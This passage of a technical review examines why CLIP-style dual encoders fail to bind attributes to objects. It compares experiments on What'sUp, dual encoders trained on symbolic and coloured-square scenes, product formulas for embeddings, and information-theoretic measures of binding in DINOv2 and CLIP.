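Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining, fine-tuning or reprojecting CLIP's embeddings cannot fix binding. LABCLIP contradicts this. It only multiplies the text embeddings by a matrix, yet it picks the correct caption about 95% of the time on simple scenes.

They support their conclusion with an experiment on What'sUp, where guessing scores 25%. CLIP scored 30.5%, a fine-tuned version scored 25.5%, and a small network that took the two embeddings as input scored 25.4%. Their dense similarity maps scored 62.6% with the same training data.

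However, when they replaced the convolutional network that scores these maps with a small transformer, accuracy fell to 29.4%, even though it received the same maps. A score near chance can therefore result from a network learning badly rather than from missing information. Koishigarina and colleagues also reached 54% on What'sUp with a matrix trained on spatial captions.

### Dual encoders trained to bind

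Uselis and colleagues think Kang and colleagues' argument implies a trade-off between recognising concepts and recognising objects. To test whether this trade-off is unavoidable, they trained dual encoders from scratch. Each encoder is a transformer with about 20 million parameters and produces a single vector of 512 numbers.

The inputs were sequences of symbols rather than pictures and sentences. One encoder received a scene with one or two objects. The other received a query, either a single factor value, such as "red", or a whole object, such as "red cube". Uselis and colleagues varied the number of factors and values, and trained on between 10% and 90% of the possible objects. The test scenes contained only the remaining objects.

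To count as correct, a model had to score the objects in a scene higher than objects made by exchanging factor values between them. A model that recognised every concept but not the pairing would therefore do poorly. Accuracy on new objects started near that level and became almost perfect once enough objects appeared in training:

| Possible objects | Share needed in training | Number of objects |
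|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% | 200 |
| 2,500 | about 30% | 750 |
| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% | 37,500 to 50,000 |

As the number of possible objects grew, the share needed in training fell, but the absolute number needed rose. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance when 30% were used in training to nearly perfect at 40%. Accuracy may have been below chance at 30% because some of the swapped objects had appeared in training, and a model that had memorised them would tend to choose them.

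The training also included hard negatives. Besides the objects in the batch, the queries included random objects, slightly altered objects and objects made by swapping attributes. Uselis and colleagues report no run without hard negatives, so their experiment shows that a dual encoder can represent binding and extend it to new objects, but not that it would learn to do so from ordinary batches. The digit experiments of Gurung and colleagues are better evidence on that question, because their models learned binding from detailed captions without hard negatives.

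The symbol sequences also made the task easier because markers showed where each object began and ended, whereas an image encoder has to separate objects without such markers. Uselis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with pictures of coloured squares, using 50 colours for the square and 50 for its border. The encoders again learned to identify new objects, even when the pictures were noisy and the squares overlapped, although these pictures are still far simpler than photographs.

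### Products of concept vectors

To explain why these models succeed and CLIP fails, Uselis and colleagues tested them the same way as CLIP, using small networks to predict a scene's embedding from its list of factor values. For the models that had learned to bind, a probe could identify new objects from the predicted embeddings.

CLIP's best scores, 21% for captions and 17% for images, are about what a network would get by predicting the right concepts and then guessing the pairing. Two colours and two shapes can make four different objects, and a random choice of two is right one time in six.

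Uselis and colleagues then fitted three formulas to the embeddings. For a scene with colours $c_1,c_2$ and shapes $s_1,s_2$, these are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{additive:}\quad & A=a_{c_1}+a_{s_1}+a_{c_2}+a_{s_2},\\
\text{product per object:}\quad & A+b^{1}_{c_1}\odot b^{1}_{s_1}+b^{2}_{c_2}\odot b^{2}_{s_2},\\
\text{global product:}\quad & A+b^{1}_{c_1}\odot b^{1}_{s_1}\odot b^{2}_{c_2}\odot b^{2}_{s_2}.
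\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the numbers above the letters show whether an object comes first or second in the scene's description. The additive formula predicted the concepts in new objects but not the objects themselves. Both product formulas did much better, and the global product did best, especially when there were many possible objects.

The invented text embeddings show why a product can extend to new objects. Their pairing coordinate is 0.3 for a red cube, −0.3 for a blue cube and −0.3 for a red sphere. Suppose that the blue sphere is missing from training. If the coordinate is a colour number times a shape number, its value for the blue sphere must be

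$$
\frac{(-0.3)\times(-0.3)}{0.3}=0.3,
$$

which is correct. If it were a colour number plus a shape number, the prediction would be −0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.9, which has the wrong sign. Tensor products use the same principle but keep the products of all pairs of coordinates.

Among about 500 models with different settings, the ones that identified new objects more accurately also tended to fit the global product formula better. When Uselis and colleagues fitted this formula to CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the concepts in new objects, but accuracy on whole objects stayed near zero.

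The correlation doesn't prove that product structure causes a model to generalise. The global product also isn't a natural rule for describing a scene. It distinguishes swapped scenes only because it has separate vectors for the first and second object. Without them, both scenes would have the same four factors. It can also give the same scene two different embeddings, depending on which object the description lists first. The models may therefore use some other multiplicative rule that this formula approximates.

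### Reading an embedding and predicting one

The poor predictions for CLIP do not contradict the success of Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes, which identified colours in scenes outside their training data, because the two tests work in opposite directions. A probe takes an embedding and identifies an object's colour, whereas the prediction networks take the colours and shapes and predict the embedding.

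The tests also differ in what was missing from the training data. The probes only had to identify familiar objects in new pairs. Because a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of its object vectors, weights that identify an object in one pair also work in another. The prediction networks had to produce vectors for objects that were not in their training data, which is only possible if the vectors of different objects follow a common rule.

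An encoder that gave every object an arbitrary vector would show the same pattern. With enough dimensions, a linear probe could recognise every familiar object in a sum of these vectors, but no network could predict the vector of a new object. The concept components of CLIP's embeddings are regular, so the embeddings are not this arbitrary, but their interaction terms may be.

Uselis and colleagues attribute the mismatch between CLIP's two encoders to this irregularity. If both encoders followed the same simple rule, their embeddings would match on new objects. Irregularity explains CLIP's failures on familiar objects less fully. Red cubes and blue spheres probably appear somewhere in CLIP's 400 million captioned training pictures, and two encoders can learn matching embeddings for particular objects without a general rule. The explanation also leaves open why training produced irregular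 encodings.

### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues ask how much binding information a vector represents, rather than whether it represents any. They describe a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code $F$ records which features are present, such as red or square, and the object code $O$ records which combinations of them are present. The binding information in a representation $Z$ is the mutual information $I(O;Z)$, the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $O$.

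Some of this information comes from recognising features, since a picture without anything red can't contain a red square. To measure only what remains, they subtract the information about features:

$$
I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z).
$$

This works because the objects in a scene determine its features. Dividing by $H(O\mid F)$, the uncertainty that remains about the objects once the features are known, gives the share of the pairing information that the representation contains.

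Binding takes many more bits in a crowded scene. If we know that a picture contains a cube and a sphere, and that one is red and the other blue, the remaining uncertainty is one bit if both pairings are equally likely. For the pictures with 18 coloured shapes that Huang and colleagues used, it is 32.9 bits. Their best probe recovered 13.9 of these from DINOv2's summary token and 31.0 from all its patch vectors. The 13.9 could be up to 1.6 bits too high, because the calculation depends on a second probe for the features. Even so, the summary token, a single vector, contained far more than the one bit needed for two objects, but less than half of what 18 objects require.

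Most of this information is in a form that CLIP's score could not use. For any given caption, the score is the dot product of the image embedding with a fixed vector, so it can use only what a linear probe can recover. Linear probes recovered only 0.3 bits. A dual encoder therefore has to encode the pairing so that a weighted sum of the coordinates can detect it. DINOv2's training never compared its vectors with captions, so it did not reward this kind of encoding.

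The pairing information in DINOv2 has some regularity. Huang and colleagues tested a probe that multiplies coordinates, using the same colour weights for all objects of the same colour and the same shape weights for all objects of the same shape. It made 58% fewer errors than always answering "absent", compared with 63% fewer for a probe with separate weights for each object. This is compatible with the global product formula failing for DINOv2, because the probe multiplies coordinates to read an embedding, whereas the formula multiplies concept vectors to produce one.

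For CLIP ViT-L/14, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the patch vectors, instead of using CLIP's final embedding. As they increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, the share of pairing information fell to 47.7%, much more slowly than the number of possible scenes grew. A version of the same model that takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224 reached 56.4% with vectors of the same length, so vector length can't be what held the first model to 47.7%. In CLEVR scenes, raising the camera so that objects hid less of one another also increased DINOv2's share, from 45.0% to 58.7%.

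### More objects in the same number of dimensions

The object vectors only need to be nearly at right angles to one another. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 vectors at exact right angles, far fewer than the 125,000 objects in the largest experiment of Uselis and colleagues, but it can hold a very large number that are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude.

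A rough calculation shows what this allows. Suppose that each of $n$ possible objects has a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, and a scene is the sum of $k$ of them. An object in the scene has a dot product of about 1 with the sum. The absent objects have dot products scattered around 0, and the highest of them is about

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2k\ln n}{d}}.
$$

For $d$ = 512 and $n$ = 125,000, this is 0.30, well below 1, when the scene has two objects. With 20 objects it is 0.96, so some absent objects would score as high as those present. The number of objects in a scene matters much more than the number of possible objects, which enters only through its logarithm.

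Scaling the sum to length one also makes crowded scenes harder to match. If the $k$ object vectors are at right angles, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the scene, which is 0.71 for two objects but 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues similarly found that the more labelled objects a COCO photograph contained, the lower its average similarity to their names. Beyond six to eight objects, the average was no higher than the similarity between object names and pictures of random noise.

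If a real encoder gave each object a random vector, red objects would have nothing in common and a search for "red" would fail. Sharing concept vectors among objects solves this but makes the objects' vectors more alike, so the interaction terms have to tell them apart. If these terms were arbitrary, the encoder would have to learn them separately for each object. A product rule instead computes them from a much smaller set of concept vectors. With three factors of 50 values each, 150 concept vectors determine the interaction terms of all 125,000 objects, or 300 if the first and second object have separate ones. Uselis and colleagues tested these models on scenes with at most two objects, so it is unknown how quickly their accuracy would fall in more crowded scenes.
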